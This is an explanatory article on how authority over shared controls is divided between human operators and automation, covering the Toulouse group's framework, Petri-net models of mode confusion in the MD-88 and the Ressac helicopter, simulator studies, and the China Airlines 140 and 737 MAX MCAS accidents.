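# Automation with preset authority: what happens when operator and machine disagree, and how control can shift at run time

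## What authority over a control means, and how designers fix it in advance

Many machines have controls that a person and a computer can both move. An airliner's autopilot moves the same control surfaces as the pilots do, a car's emergency-braking system applies the same brakes as the driver, and a remotely operated robot can steer itself or be steered by an operator with a joystick. Most of the time their commands agree, or only one of them is active. When they disagree, one has to take precedence, and engineers usually decide which when they design the machine. Researchers who study human-machine systems treat this as a question of authority, meaning the power of one agent, human or artificial, to control something at the expense of another.

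In 2009 the Toulouse researchers Frédéric Dehais, Stéphane Mercier and Catherine Tessier argued that it is dangerous to fix the division of authority between operator and machine in advance. They were writing about unmanned vehicles but drew their evidence from aviation, where they counted twenty accidents in twenty years in which problems of authority sharing between the crew and the on-board systems were a precursor. They blamed these problems on interfaces that allow no dialogue between crew and machine, and on designers setting the systems' authority in advance, so that it fails to adapt when it conflicts with the crew's actions. They wrote that crews in such a conflict may lose their grasp of the situation and persist in a task that no longer makes sense.

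The abstract of the 2009 paper gives only the total of twenty accidents, without naming them. That total is good evidence that the pattern recurs, but it cannot show how often a preset rule worked as intended when the crew disagreed, or whether a more flexible rule would have saved any of the twenty aircraft. Dehais, Goudou and colleagues, in *Towards an anticipatory agent to help pilots*, had already used incident and accident analyses to argue that conflicts in flight, whether between crew and system or between pilot and copilot, disrupt the crew's thinking. Aubert, Corjon and colleagues (2010), in *Improving situation awareness of a single human operator*, made the same complaint about ground stations that control several drones, where predefined roles do not adapt to abnormal operation and so provoke conflict.

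### Three rights over a resource

The Toulouse group developed a vocabulary for describing who prevails more precisely than "in control" and "not in control" allow. It starts from the resource, which is anything an agent needs to reach a goal. In *Authority management in human-robot systems*, Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2010) count physical things as resources, such as a sensor or stored energy, and immaterial ones, such as a piece of information, a task or an operator's instruction. The difficult cases are resources that two agents cannot use at once. The standard example is a steering wheel, which cannot point left for the operator and right for the robot at the same time.

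An agent can hold up to three rights over such a resource. *Access* lets it use the resource to reach a goal if the other agent is not using it. *Preemptability* lets it take the resource at any moment, even while the other agent is using it. A *control guarantee* ensures that once the agent has the resource, the other agent cannot take it away. Mercier and his co-authors rank the rights in that order, from weakest to strongest.

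Authority in this sense is always a relation between two agents. In a driving-school car with two sets of pedals, the instructor can overrule the learner's use of the brakes, but this does not determine whether either of them can overrule an automatic braking system in the same car, or be overruled by it. Three agents make three pairs, and a designer has to settle authority separately for each pair and each resource. This is also why the group prefers "authority" to the more common "autonomy", which describes only the machine.

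When two agents share a control, an agent with access has a control guarantee exactly when the other agent lacks preemptability. Suppose an operator and a robot both have access to a steering wheel, but neither can preempt the other. Each has to wait for the other to let go, so each is sure of keeping the wheel once it has it. If the operator is given preemptability, she can take the wheel whenever she likes, so the robot loses its guarantee even though its right of access has not changed. If the robot is given preemptability as well, the operator also loses her guarantee. A designer who sets access and preemptability for both agents therefore also determines which of them has a guarantee.

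There are six possible combinations. Two of them are mirror images of others, with the agents swapped, which leaves four distinct kinds:

| Agent X has | Agent Y has | X can take the resource | Y can take the resource | Sure of keeping it | Kind of relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access | Preemptability | Never | At any moment | Y | Y excludes X |
| Access | Preemptability | When Y releases it | At any moment | Y | Y outranks X |
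| Preemptability | Preemptability | At any moment | At any moment | Neither | Competition |
| Access | Access | When Y releases it | When X releases it | Whichever agent holds it | Cooperation |

"Cooperation" means only that neither agent can take the resource from the other, so an operator who has only access and sees the robot heading for a ditch must wait until it releases the wheel. In the competitive state, the two can take the wheel from each other indefinitely, and Mercier and colleagues call the resulting behaviour inefficient or even dangerous. *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2012) goes further and treats every joint state except access/access as a potential conflict, including the familiar arrangement in which the human outranks the machine.

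The table records who may take a resource, not who is using it. For example, an autopilot can disconnect itself without the crew noticing, in which case the pilots have full authority over the controls but nobody is flying the aircraft.

### The usual preset rules

The most common rule lets the human take over at any time. For example, when a driver using cruise control presses the brake pedal, the system releases the throttle. In the vocabulary above, the machine has access and the human has preemptability. Mercier and colleagues assign the same rights in their example of a robot whose operator can take over the steering wheel by moving a joystick.

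A designer can also have the machine block certain inputs. Many automatic gearboxes will not engage reverse while the car is travelling forwards at speed, however firmly the driver moves the lever. The driver can still use the other gears normally. Some protections block the input completely, while others resist it but can be overridden with more force.

Another rule gives the machine control when someone or something crosses a limit. Automatic emergency braking leaves the brakes to the driver until a collision is close, then applies them itself. Tessier and Dehais give the example of an aircraft about to leave its flight domain, the range of conditions in which it can fly safely. They also include the loss of communication with a remote operator, after which the machine continues alone.

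Authority in emergency braking is preset, even though control of the brakes passes between driver and system in the middle of a journey. The designer chose the limit at which control passes and decided who prevails on each side of it, and the driver's disagreement changes neither. In all these cases, authority is preset because the conflict itself cannot alter the rule.

A rule that designers fix in advance can still surprise the operator. Tessier and Dehais distinguish changes of authority that the procedures or mission plan provide for from unexpected ones, and they count the machine's takeover at a limit as unexpected. The operator's own intervention is also unexpected, because the machine's plan does not provide for it. She may take over because she has detected a failure or for some reason of her own.

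### Levels of automation and their critics

For decades, engineers have usually specified authority with a scale of levels of automation, and rarely resource by resource. Most such scales go back to the ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people control remote undersea vehicles at different degrees of automation. At the lowest level, the human does all the deciding; around the middle, the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the human approves; at the highest, the computer decides and acts on its own. Later researchers applied the ten levels separately to four stages of a task (perceiving, analysing, deciding and acting), so that a system could be highly automated in one stage and barely automated in another.

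A level is in effect a package of preset authority. A designer who chooses level five rather than level seven settles, for many resources at once, what the human does, what the machine does and who must ask whom. Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2008), in *Adaptive Autonomy for a Human-Robot Architecture*, object that designers define the levels a priori, that the split of tasks within each level is static, and that the number of levels is necessarily limited, which rules out any fine sharing of tasks as the situation develops. Leal, Bouchet and colleagues (2009), in *Conception de l'Interaction Homme-Machine et Partage d'Autorité*, reported that most unmanned aircraft systems offered only two modes, full manual and full automatic, so their operators could not steer by hand while the machine held the altitude.

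Tessier and Dehais add that the scales lack rules for switching between levels. A scale may describe precisely what a robot does at levels four and five without specifying whether a failing battery or an unresponsive operator is a reason to move from one to the other. They also find the scales either so general that they leave out the mission and its surroundings or so specific that they fit only one system.

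Another objection is that the order of the levels is a poor guide to how much help a machine will need on a given day. Higher levels usually mean that the machine can handle more abstract tasks, such as analysis and planning. *Premières pistes pour l'autonomie adaptative sans niveaux* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2008) considers what happens when a robot with those abilities loses a basic function. The operator has to step in, just as she would for a robot on a "lower" level. The order may still hold for the difficulty of the tasks.

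The Toulouse researchers were proposing a replacement, which gave them a reason to find fault. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, by Jamieson and Skraaning, reports that practitioners with no such stake reached similar conclusions. It cites a 2013 working-group report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had begun with rigid, explicitly defined levels for the flight deck. After some experience, several of these airlines concluded that the scheme "assumed a linear hierarchy that does not exist". Pilots select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management computer independently and in many combinations, which cannot be ranked on a single scale. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. Engineers who automate oil drilling spent five or six meetings on the idea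 of levels and judged it unfit for their purpose.

The experimental support for these scales is also weaker than their long use suggests. A 2014 review pooled 18 studies and found that the degree of automation predicted performance, workload and awareness of the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 used participants other than students. They examined routine performance of the main task in those four studies and in their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators. More automation went with better performance in one of the five studies, worse performance in another, and no difference in the other three. Five small studies with very different tasks cannot prove that levels have no effect, but a designer could hardly base a safety case on these results. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the predictions may hold for simple work.

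Jamieson and Skraaning were replying to David Kaber, a human factors researcher who defended levels of automation. Kaber conceded that results had been inconsistent but argued that the scales are handy and that nobody should discard them before something better exists. He also pointed to the car industry, which had adopted a six-level scale from the standards body SAE. But the 2016 edition of that scale leaves out automated emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, which matter for authority because they intervene in braking and steering while a human is driving.

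All of this is a stronger argument against levels of automation than against preset authority. A designer could drop the levels and still decide in advance, for each function, whether the operator or the machine prevails. The airlines that dropped their rigid levels gave pilots more freedom to choose among the automatic functions, but nothing in the account suggests that they changed what happens when a pilot and one of those functions disagree.

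### Who may change the allocation

In *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, Hardin and Goodrich (2009) classify schemes for varying the division of work during use by who may change the machine's level of autonomy. Under *adjustable autonomy*, only the human supervisor may change it. Under *adaptive autonomy*, only the machine may. Under *mixed initiative*, both may. Some authors use "adjustable" for all three.

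Tessier and Dehais describe a weakness in each scheme. Adaptive autonomy reacts quickly and gives well-defined behaviour in situations the designers foresaw, but an operator who thinks the machine is behaving wrongly cannot take over when she wants to. Adjustable autonomy gives her that power, but performance suffers whenever she is slow or mistaken. Mixed initiative is meant to combine the strengths of operator and machine, and Tessier and Dehais judge it the best approach in principle, provided the designers tune it properly.

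Hardin and Goodrich tested the three schemes in a simulated wilderness search. Each participant supervised 200 robotic searchers, which had ten minutes to find five missing people, and sorted the objects the searchers found. The schemes differed in who could switch searchers from a coarse sweep of the terrain to a fine search around a clue. In the adaptive version, the participant only sorted objects, and when she marked one as belonging to a missing person, some of the searchers began a fine search around it on their own. In the adjustable version, she ordered every such change herself. In the mixed version, either she or the searchers could start the change.

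Hardin and Goodrich found that mixed initiative performed best overall, whatever the supervisor's workload or expertise, but its advantage depended on the conditions. In the first experiment, with 12 participants, the schemes differed only on measures that the experimenters had rated as of low importance, such as the distance the searchers covered. In the second, with 18 participants, they made human guidance more valuable by slowing the searchers down and halving their chance of noticing an object, and the schemes then differed on more important measures. Hardin and Goodrich acknowledge that these settings were less realistic. They also say that for mixed initiative to work with large teams, the robots must be able to make progress without waiting for human input, and the interface must let the supervisor quickly grasp and change what the robots are doing.

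When the supervisor sent some of the searchers to another area, however, they went, so she and the searchers never competed for the same control. The experiment is evidence about who should start a change in the division of work, but it doesn't show who should prevail when two agents give the same control conflicting commands. Mercier and colleagues found that gap elsewhere in the literature on mixed initiative. They discuss a model in which humans and artificial agents compare their decisions and detect inconsistencies, and note that its designers do not say who should have priority when one appears.

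Most of the systems that Mercier and colleagues reviewed gave the human authority by default. They observed in 2008 that the machine usually accepts the operator's inputs without evaluating them, as though the operator could not be wrong. They thought it reasonable for the operator to keep control over the machine, but they objected to designs that check the machine for failures and never check the operator. This objection led them towards a controller that could reassign authority in either direction between operator and machine when it detected a conflict.

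## How operator and machine come into conflict, and how a model can detect it

A controller can reassign authority during a conflict only if it has a definition of conflict that a computer can apply. *What the heck is it doing?*, a 2012 paper by Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais of the Toulouse group, defines operator and machine as in conflict when their actions tend to take the system to different states and the discrepancy matters for safety or for the mission. Each action may still make sense within the plan of the agent that performs it. Tessier and Dehais instead define conflict by goals, so that one agent is in conflict with another if the other's goals prevent it from achieving its own. The definition by actions covers more cases, because two agents with the same goal can still work against each other.

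Pizziol and colleagues distinguish three kinds of conflict, which they illustrate with two agents flying one aircraft. In a *logical conflict*, the goals contradict each other. For example, the aircraft is at 4,000 feet, and one agent tries to climb to 6,000 while the other tries to descend to 2,000. In a *physical conflict*, the goals are independent, but both depend on a resource that is limited or that the agents cannot share. For example, one agent controls the climb and the other the turn, but the engines may not have enough thrust to achieve both rates at once. In a *knowledge conflict*, the agents have compatible goals but different information. For example, both are trying to reach 5,000 feet, but one estimates the current altitude at 6,000 and descends, while the other estimates it at 4,000 and climbs.

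A rule about who prevails works better for some of these conflicts than for others. It can settle who gets the thrust or whose target altitude counts. In the knowledge conflict, giving one agent priority would end the struggle over the controls, but if that agent is wrong about the altitude, the aircraft will go the wrong way unopposed. Pizziol and colleagues concentrate on knowledge conflicts, particularly those that begin with an *automation surprise*, in which the automation behaves in a way its operator did not expect and cannot explain.

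### Petri nets and dead transitions

To look for such conflicts in a design, they used Petri nets, which are diagrams of systems that move between distinct states. A Petri net has *places*, which stand for states, and *transitions*, which stand for changes between states. Arrows run from places to transitions and from transitions to places. A token in a place means that the state currently holds. A transition can fire only when the places that lead into it hold enough tokens and the event attached to it occurs, such as an aircraft reaching a waypoint. When it fires, it removes tokens from those places and adds tokens to the places it leads to.

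Let M(p) be the number of tokens in place p, and let transition t take a(p,t) tokens from p and put b(p,t) tokens into it. The transition can fire when M(p) ≥ a(p,t) for every place p. After it fires, each place p holds M(p) − a(p,t) + b(p,t) tokens. A transition is dead if it can never fire from the current arrangement of tokens onward.

Suppose a device has to go from state S1 to state S2, and both the operator and the machine can change its state. The model gives each of them a token that records the device's state as far as that agent can tell. In a sound design, one shared transition needs both tokens in S1 and moves both to S2. In a faulty design, the machine has an additional transition that moves only its own token. After this transition fires, the machine's token is in S2 but the operator's is still in S1. The shared transition is then dead, meaning it can no longer fire, because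 it needs both tokens in S1.

A person reading the labels can see that the two tokens disagree, but a program would need a list of every combination of labels that should never occur together. Pizziol and colleagues consider such a list almost impossible to write. A program can detect a dead transition from the structure of the net, whatever the labels mean.

### The MD-88 altitude capture

The autopilot of the MD-88 airliner can stop a climb at an altitude the pilot chooses. Setting this target altitude arms a function called altitude capture. The pilot also chooses whether to climb at a fixed vertical speed or a fixed airspeed. Close to the target, the autopilot switches by itself to a mode that levels the aircraft off smoothly, and this switch disarms altitude capture. When the aircraft reaches the target, the autopilot switches to a mode that holds the altitude.

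*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) retells a case from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Air traffic control cleared one crew to climb from 2,100 to 5,000 feet. The captain set 5,000 feet as the target, which armed the altitude capture, and selected a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute. As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, he switched to a climb at fixed airspeed. Three seconds later, the autopilot entered the levelling-off mode and disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical-speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute.

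Until then, turning the wheel would only have changed how fast the aircraft reached 5,000 feet. Now it took the autopilot out of the levelling-off mode, and because the capture was no longer armed, the autopilot would not stop the climb at 5,000 feet. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said as the aircraft passed that altitude. He pressed the altitude-hold button, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

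In the Petri net, the transition to holding altitude can fire only if the capture is armed or the autopilot is in the levelling-off mode. The autopilot had removed the token for one condition, and the captain had removed the other. When the aircraft reached 5,000 feet, the transition was dead, so the event had no effect.

The only sign of the change was that the display window showing the capture as armed went blank. Nobody reacts to a display in a tenth of a second, so the captain must already have been reaching for the wheel. A better display could not have prevented the action, but it might have helped him in the 15 seconds or so before the aircraft reached 5,000 feet.

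Rushby found the same flaw by another method. He described the autopilot as a set of states and rules, then separately described what a pilot might plausibly expect, which is that the capture, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot disarms it. A program searched all possible sequences of events for one that made the two descriptions disagree, and it found the captain's sequence in 0.24 seconds. Rushby also tested a repair that Leveson and Palmer had suggested, keeping the capture armed until the autopilot is holding the altitude. The program then found a new problem, in which a pilot who pressed altitude hold partway up would disarm the capture without expecting to. Rushby says he does not know whether his description matches the real MD-88 autopilot, so his results are evidence about the method more than about the aircraft.

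### The Ressac flight

Pizziol and colleagues' other case happened outdoors in July 2011, when Onera, the French aerospace research centre, was testing the flight-planning software of its unmanned helicopter, Ressac. The plan had three phases: fly to waypoint alpha, then beta, then gamma. One pilot sat at the ground station and another stood in the field. A safety pilot could take over at any time with a switch that cut off the automatic control. The helicopter's software had no information about the switch's position.

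During the first phase it began to rain, and the safety pilot took over to land. On the way he flew over waypoint alpha without meaning to. The rain then stopped, and he handed control back so the helicopter could resume its plan.

| Event | Phase in the software | Phase in the operators' procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Helicopter heads for alpha | 1 | 1 |
| Rain starts and the safety pilot takes over | 1 | 1, suspended |
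| Helicopter passes over alpha | 2 | 1, suspended |
| Rain stops and the autopilot resumes | 2, heading for beta | 1, expecting alpha |

The design allowed a change of phase only under automatic control. Because the software could not register the switch out of automatic control, its record still showed automatic control, and it counted alpha as reached. It sent a message to the ground station, but the team had suspended the procedure it was supposed to update. When the helicopter set off for beta, the operators took its behaviour for a failure and began to panic. None of the dozen or so other team members present interpreted it correctly either. In the Petri net, the operators' transition from phase 1 to phase 2 is dead, because the message that would fire it has already arrived and is no longer available.

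Nobody on the Ressac team disputed the safety pilot's authority. He had preemptability and used it for a good reason, and the machine released control at once. The conflict developed while he had control but became apparent only after he gave it back. The MD-88 captain was likewise entitled to turn the wheel, and the autopilot carried out his command. A preset rule in the human's favour therefore offers no protection against a knowledge conflict. A rule in the machine's favour would have helped in the MD-88 case, because an autopilot that blocked new climb commands during the levelling-off would have stopped at 5,000 feet. But the captain's wheel would then have stopped working for a few seconds in every climb, and a control that sometimes has no effect is another familiar source of surprise.

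### Hidden transitions and two repairs

Pizziol and colleagues call a change of state *hidden* when the other agent can see neither the change nor its consequences. *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation* (Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, 2014) later distinguished hidden transitions, for which the machine gives no feedback, from *unseen* ones, for which feedback exists but the pilot misses it. A hidden transition is a design defect, but an unseen one may happen even with a reasonable display. The MD-88's blank window only just counts as unseen.

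The 2012 paper proposes two repairs. Designers can remove the machine's right to make the change alone, so that the decision is shared. Ressac's software would then have needed the operators' confirmation before moving to phase 2. Alternatively, designers can allow the change and inform the other agent, which works well when that agent is a computer. If the safety pilot's switch had sent a signal to the software, the software should have stayed in phase 1 when the helicopter crossed alpha.

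Informing a human is less certain, because a person may miss or misread the message. Pizziol and colleagues represent this with a *pseudo-firing*, after which the model no longer places the operator's token definitely in one state. The operator may have registered the change or may still be working from the old state, and the net cannot show which. Good displays make the operator more likely to notice a change, but the MD-88 display gave the captain an empty window. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends that a system give clear notice of every mode change, keep the current mode permanently visible and show the conditions under which it will switch to another.

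A shared decision can fail in a different way if the human does not answer. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in a formal model of a pilot and a software assistant that compares position sensors. The assistant alerts the pilot when the sensor in use becomes unreliable, and the pilot agrees or disagrees. When the researchers dropped the assumption that the pilot always replies, their analysis tool found a two-step sequence in which the aircraft kept using the unreliable sensor, although a reliable one was available and the pilot had never objected to switching. In their extended design, the assistant can switch sensors by itself if the pilot has not responded within five seconds and the error is serious enough. This removes the deadlock, but it again lets the machine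 make a change alone, just when the pilot has shown that he is not attending to its messages.

### Testing the predictions on pilots

The MD-88 and Ressac models were built after the surprises they explain, so the modellers already knew what the nets had to show. In the 2014 paper, Pizziol and colleagues tried to predict conflicts instead. They designed an autopilot with features taken from existing ones, modelled it as a Petri net and found three automatic transitions that could leave the net blocked. They then tested all three situations in a flight simulator with ten light-aircraft pilots, who had between 55 and 12,000 hours of flying experience.

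In the first situation, air traffic control told the pilot to level off because of another aircraft 600 feet above. The aircraft was close to its maximum speed, and the autopilot climbed to slow it down. In the second, a gust briefly pushed the aircraft over its speed limit, which disconnected the autopilot just before it was due to level off. The overspeed alarm suppressed the disconnection alarm. In the third, the aircraft approached its speed limit during a descent. The autopilot's rule was to climb, but the selected altitude was below the aircraft, so it leveled off.

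| What the autopilot did | Pilots who met the conflict | Noticed it | Resolved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbed when told to level off | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Disconnected near the target altitude | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Levelled off when told to descend | 9 | 8 | 1 |

The eight pilots who failed to resolve the first conflict all said afterwards that they had noticed neither the mode change nor the excess altitude, although the experimenters had credited one of them with noticing at the time. In the second conflict, half the pilots took 18 seconds or longer to do anything useful, although pressing one button would have been enough. After the third conflict, only one pilot said he had understood the autopilot's behaviour. Like the Ressac team, the others thought it had failed.

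These results are striking because the pilots were well prepared. The experimenters had told them to expect abnormal situations, taught them the autopilot's logic until they could recite it, and triggered the same three events during an hour of training. An airline crew encountering such a transition for the first time would be less prepared for it than these pilots, though more experienced with automation.

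The experiment is weaker as a test of the Petri nets. It included only transitions that the model had classed as dangerous, so it cannot show whether pilots would have coped better with those classed as safe. All the pilots met the conflicts in the same order, and workload differed from one conflict to another. The model also treats the three transitions alike, although the pilots resolved one of them far more often than the other two. Pizziol and colleagues conclude that designers need experiments as well as formal analysis to judge how serious a conflict is, and they do not claim that their method finds every conflict.

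If a transition proves dangerous, they suggest changing the logic, improving the feedback or training operators repeatedly. The logic cannot always be changed, because no autopilot can fly an aircraft outside the limits within which its control laws hold. Better feedback could include the reason for the machine's action. In the third situation, the display might have read "Level-off because speed is excessive and vertical speed is inconsistent".

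### What the models leave out

Petri nets suit what Pizziol and colleagues call scripted domains, in which a procedure defines the possible states and distinct events move the system between them. Autopilot modes and flight plans fit that description, but a driver's gradual drift out of lane fits only if somebody first decides where one state ends and the next begins. People also have to build the nets by hand, and the analysis cannot identify a transition as dead if the modeller left it out.

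The model of the operator is harder to justify than the model of the machine. Rushby had to guess what a pilot expects. To avoid such guesses, Pizziol and colleagues inferred the pilot's awareness from his actions and the feedback he received, but they then had to assume that he knows the autopilot's logic and the meaning of every signal. Their nets therefore cannot reveal a surprise caused by a pilot misremembering the rules, whereas Rushby could model a forgetful operator by adding one rule.

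*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) replaced part of the manual work with machine learning. The researchers generated a driver's behaviour with ACT-R, a computer simulation of human perception and decision-making, and used an algorithm to condense that behaviour into a small set of states and transitions. Another program then treated driver and automation as opponents in a game and searched for a strategy that would keep the car safe whatever the modelled driver did. The safety guarantee depends on the accuracy of the driver model, which was learned from simulated behaviour in a simplified driving task. The researchers plan to refine the model whenever a test against the full simulation fails, but had not yet done so. Their method also runs at design time, before anyone is driving.

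### Detecting a conflict while it happens

A controller that reassigns authority has to recognise a conflict during the mission. The Toulouse group had been working towards this since at least 2006, when Lesire and Tessier combined Petri nets with particle filtering, a statistical technique for tracking a changing system from uncertain measurements, in *A Hybrid Model for Situation Monitoring and Conflict Prediction*. Tessier and Dehais later described a monitor that estimates the states of the machine, the operator and the interaction between them. It reports a conflict when the Petri net reaches a dead marking or when the operator's behaviour matches a known pattern of trouble.

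The machine can report its own state, but what the operator currently knows has to be inferred. Pizziol and colleagues outlined a way to do this in 2014. Their monitor would be based on the assumptions that pilots follow the manual and that they miss feedback more often than they make slips. When a pilot's action looked wrong, the monitor would search backwards for a message and check whether the action would be correct if the pilot had missed it. The MD-88 captain's turn of the wheel is an example, because it was right for an autopilot that had not yet started to level off. The method still needed development before anyone could test it in real time.

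Many methods of measuring an operator's awareness require the experimenter to pause the task and question the operator, which is infeasible in many real operations (Smith, 2025, *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*). Researchers have therefore looked for signs they can record without interrupting the operator.

*Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that comes close to detecting a knowledge conflict as it develops. The robot follows a person through a house where somebody has moved most of the objects. It keeps one map of where things are and another of where the person probably thinks they are, which it updates by working out what the person could have seen from each position. Where the maps differ by more than a set distance, the robot treats the person as mistaken and can point out the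 objects that matter for the task. Most of the evaluation took place in a simulator, in scenarios of about a minute, and the robot started with a complete map. The robot also counts an object as known once it has been in the person's field of view, so it would treat an operator who looked at a display without taking it in as informed. Unseen transitions are lapses of this kind. The maps also cover only the locations of objects, whereas the Ressac team was wrong about a phase in a plan.

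Physical disagreement is much easier to measure. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which driver and automation act on the same steering wheel. The researchers multiplied the two steering torques, counting only those above 0.2 newton-metres, and reversed the sign, so a positive result means that driver and automation are pushing in opposite directions. A car could compute this continuously without modelling the driver's mind. However, the result doesn't show why the two disagree, and the measure works only when both push at once. The MD-88 autopilot yielded as soon as the captain turned the wheel, and Ressac's was disconnected while the safety pilot flew, so an equivalent measure would have detected neither conflict as it developed.

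## Accidents in which a preset rule met a contrary crew

The MD-88 crew were in a simulator and Ressac had nobody on board, but similar conflicts have occurred on airliners carrying passengers. Investigators have reconstructed several second by second from the flight recorders. Most of these accidents involve pitch, the angle of the aircraft's nose above or below the horizon.

Two sets of surfaces at the tail control pitch. The elevators are hinged panels that the pilot moves by pushing or pulling the control column. They are attached to the horizontal stabiliser, a much larger surface that tilts slowly to balance the aircraft so that the pilot does not have to hold a steady force on the column. Pilots call this trim. If the stabiliser moves far enough the wrong way, the elevators can no longer compensate.

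### China Airlines 140, Nagoya, 1994

On the evening of 26 April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300-600R was flying a manual approach to Nagoya when he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which sets the aircraft to abandon the landing and climb. But he and the captain still wanted to land. A hundred seconds later the aircraft hit the ground near the end of the runway, and 264 of the 271 people on board died.

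The preset rule split control of pitch between the crew and the autopilot. In go-around mode, a pilot could override the autopilot's commands to the elevators by pushing hard enough on the control wheel. But the autopilot still controlled the stabiliser, and the pilots' trim switches had no effect until they disconnected the autopilot, which took one press of a button.

Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, in *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), reconstructed the sequence as follows:

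| Seconds after the lever | Crew | Aircraft and automation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First officer triggers the lever at about 1,070 feet | Thrust increases |
| 5 | Captain points out the mistake; first officer is pushing the wheel | Aircraft levels off above its approach path |
| 13 | One of the pilots engages both autopilots | Autopilots enter go-around mode |
| 15 | First officer apparently tries the trim switch, without effect | Stabiliser starts to move from 5.3° nose-up |
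| 32 | First officer is still pushing | Stabiliser reaches 12.3°, close to its limit |
| 44 | First officer disconnects the autopilots | Stabiliser stays at 12.3° |
| 52 | First officer has eased his push slightly | Stall protection increases thrust, which raises the nose |
| 58 | Captain takes over and pushes the wheel fully forward | Aircraft begins to climb |
| 66 | Captain gives up the landing and adds thrust | Climb steepens |
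| 81 | Captain is still trying to lower the nose | Nose is 53° up and the aircraft has stalled |
| 100 | | Aircraft hits the ground |

At first, the two inputs roughly cancelled out. The aircraft descended towards its normal approach path, so the captain had some reason to think that pushing was working. But the stabiliser and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, and as the stabiliser kept tilting, its effect became greater than any the first officer could produce with the wheel.

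The commission could not establish who engaged the autopilots or why. It thought the crew might have hoped to select landing mode and let the autopilots bring the aircraft back to the approach path. The captain told the first officer twice more that the aircraft was in go-around mode, but the mode never changed. To leave go-around mode, the crew had to select a new vertical guidance mode and a new lateral one. Pressing the landing-mode button was not enough, and the manual did not explain this clearly.

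The pilots also had some reason to push against the autopilot. In some phases of an approach, A300-600R pilots could help the autopilot by applying force to the wheel. The captain had also flown Boeing 747s, and the commission thought he might have expected the override to work as it did on those aircraft. The A300 manual described the override as protection against a malfunctioning autopilot but told pilots not to use it when the autopilot was working normally. A pilot who suspected a fault had no criterion for deciding which instruction applied.

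For most of the hundred seconds, the crew could simply have disconnected the autopilots and trimmed the stabiliser back, or accepted the go-around and climbed away. When the first officer did disconnect the autopilots, 56 seconds remained. The rule no longer blocked the crew, who had full authority over the stabiliser, but it was still where the autopilot had left it. Nobody used the trim effectively. The captain operated it only intermittently after the aircraft had begun to climb, and the commission concluded that he did not know the stabiliser's position.

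A warning sound might have alerted the crew to the stabiliser's movement. During the development of the A300-600, a "whooler" sounded whenever the stabiliser kept moving, in both manual and automatic flight. British regulators asked Airbus to reduce its excessive sounding during automatic landings, and Airbus disabled it whenever the autopilot was flying. The remaining cues were two position indicators and a pair of turning wheels on the console between the pilots. The cockpit was dark, and the captain was probably looking out at the runway.

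Airbus knew that crews opposing the autopilot had brought aircraft into a similar state in 1985, in 1989 at Helsinki and in 1991 at Moscow. After the first incident, it introduced a modification that disconnected the autopilot when a pilot applied more than 15 kilograms of force to the wheel, except in go-around mode. In June 1993 Airbus offered a second modification that extended the disconnection to go-around mode above 400 feet. It classed the change as "recommended", and China Airlines decided to install it the next time each flight computer needed repair. No computer went for repair in the ten months before the accident.

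The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission considered that this modification would have prevented the aircraft from getting out of trim. After the accident, the French, Japanese, Taiwanese and US authorities made it compulsory, and China Airlines had finished installing it by September 1994. According to the commission, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) wanted the autopilot to disconnect at any altitude and in any mode, and wanted a noticeable alert whenever the stabiliser moved, whatever had commanded it.

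Letting force disconnect the autopilot carries its own risk. A later NTSB letter quotes a warning to crews of another airliner, the MD-11, that applying force to the controls with the autopilot engaged had caused disconnections followed by abrupt manoeuvres. A pilot who is already pushing hard when the autopilot disconnects may suddenly get far more control movement than he wants.

### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302

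Boeing's 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and further forward. In some manoeuvres near a stall, they made the control column feel lighter than the regulations allow. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, exceeded a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down so that the pilot had to pull harder. It was active only in manual flight with the flaps up.

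The US aviation regulator described how MCAS originally worked in the review it published when it cleared the aircraft to fly again (FAA, 2020). MCAS took its angle-of-attack reading from a single sensor. It could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full command lasted about nine seconds. Either pilot could override it with the electric trim switch on the control wheel, or disable it with two cut-out switches on the centre console.

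On paper, the pilot had priority over MCAS. But when he released the trim switch, MCAS reset, and if the sensor still indicated a high angle of attack, it trimmed nose-down again five seconds later. It added the same amount each time, however far the stabiliser had already moved. If MCAS adds 2.5 degrees in each cycle and the pilot takes back 2, then after five cycles the stabiliser is 2.5 degrees further nose-down than at the start, even though the pilot overrode MCAS every time.

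Pulling back on the column did not stop MCAS either. On earlier 737s, pulling back interrupted nose-down trim movement. Boeing disabled that interruption for MCAS commands because MCAS had to operate while a pilot was pulling. Pilots who knew the older aircraft lost a familiar way to stop the stabiliser, and Boeing had not described MCAS in their manuals.

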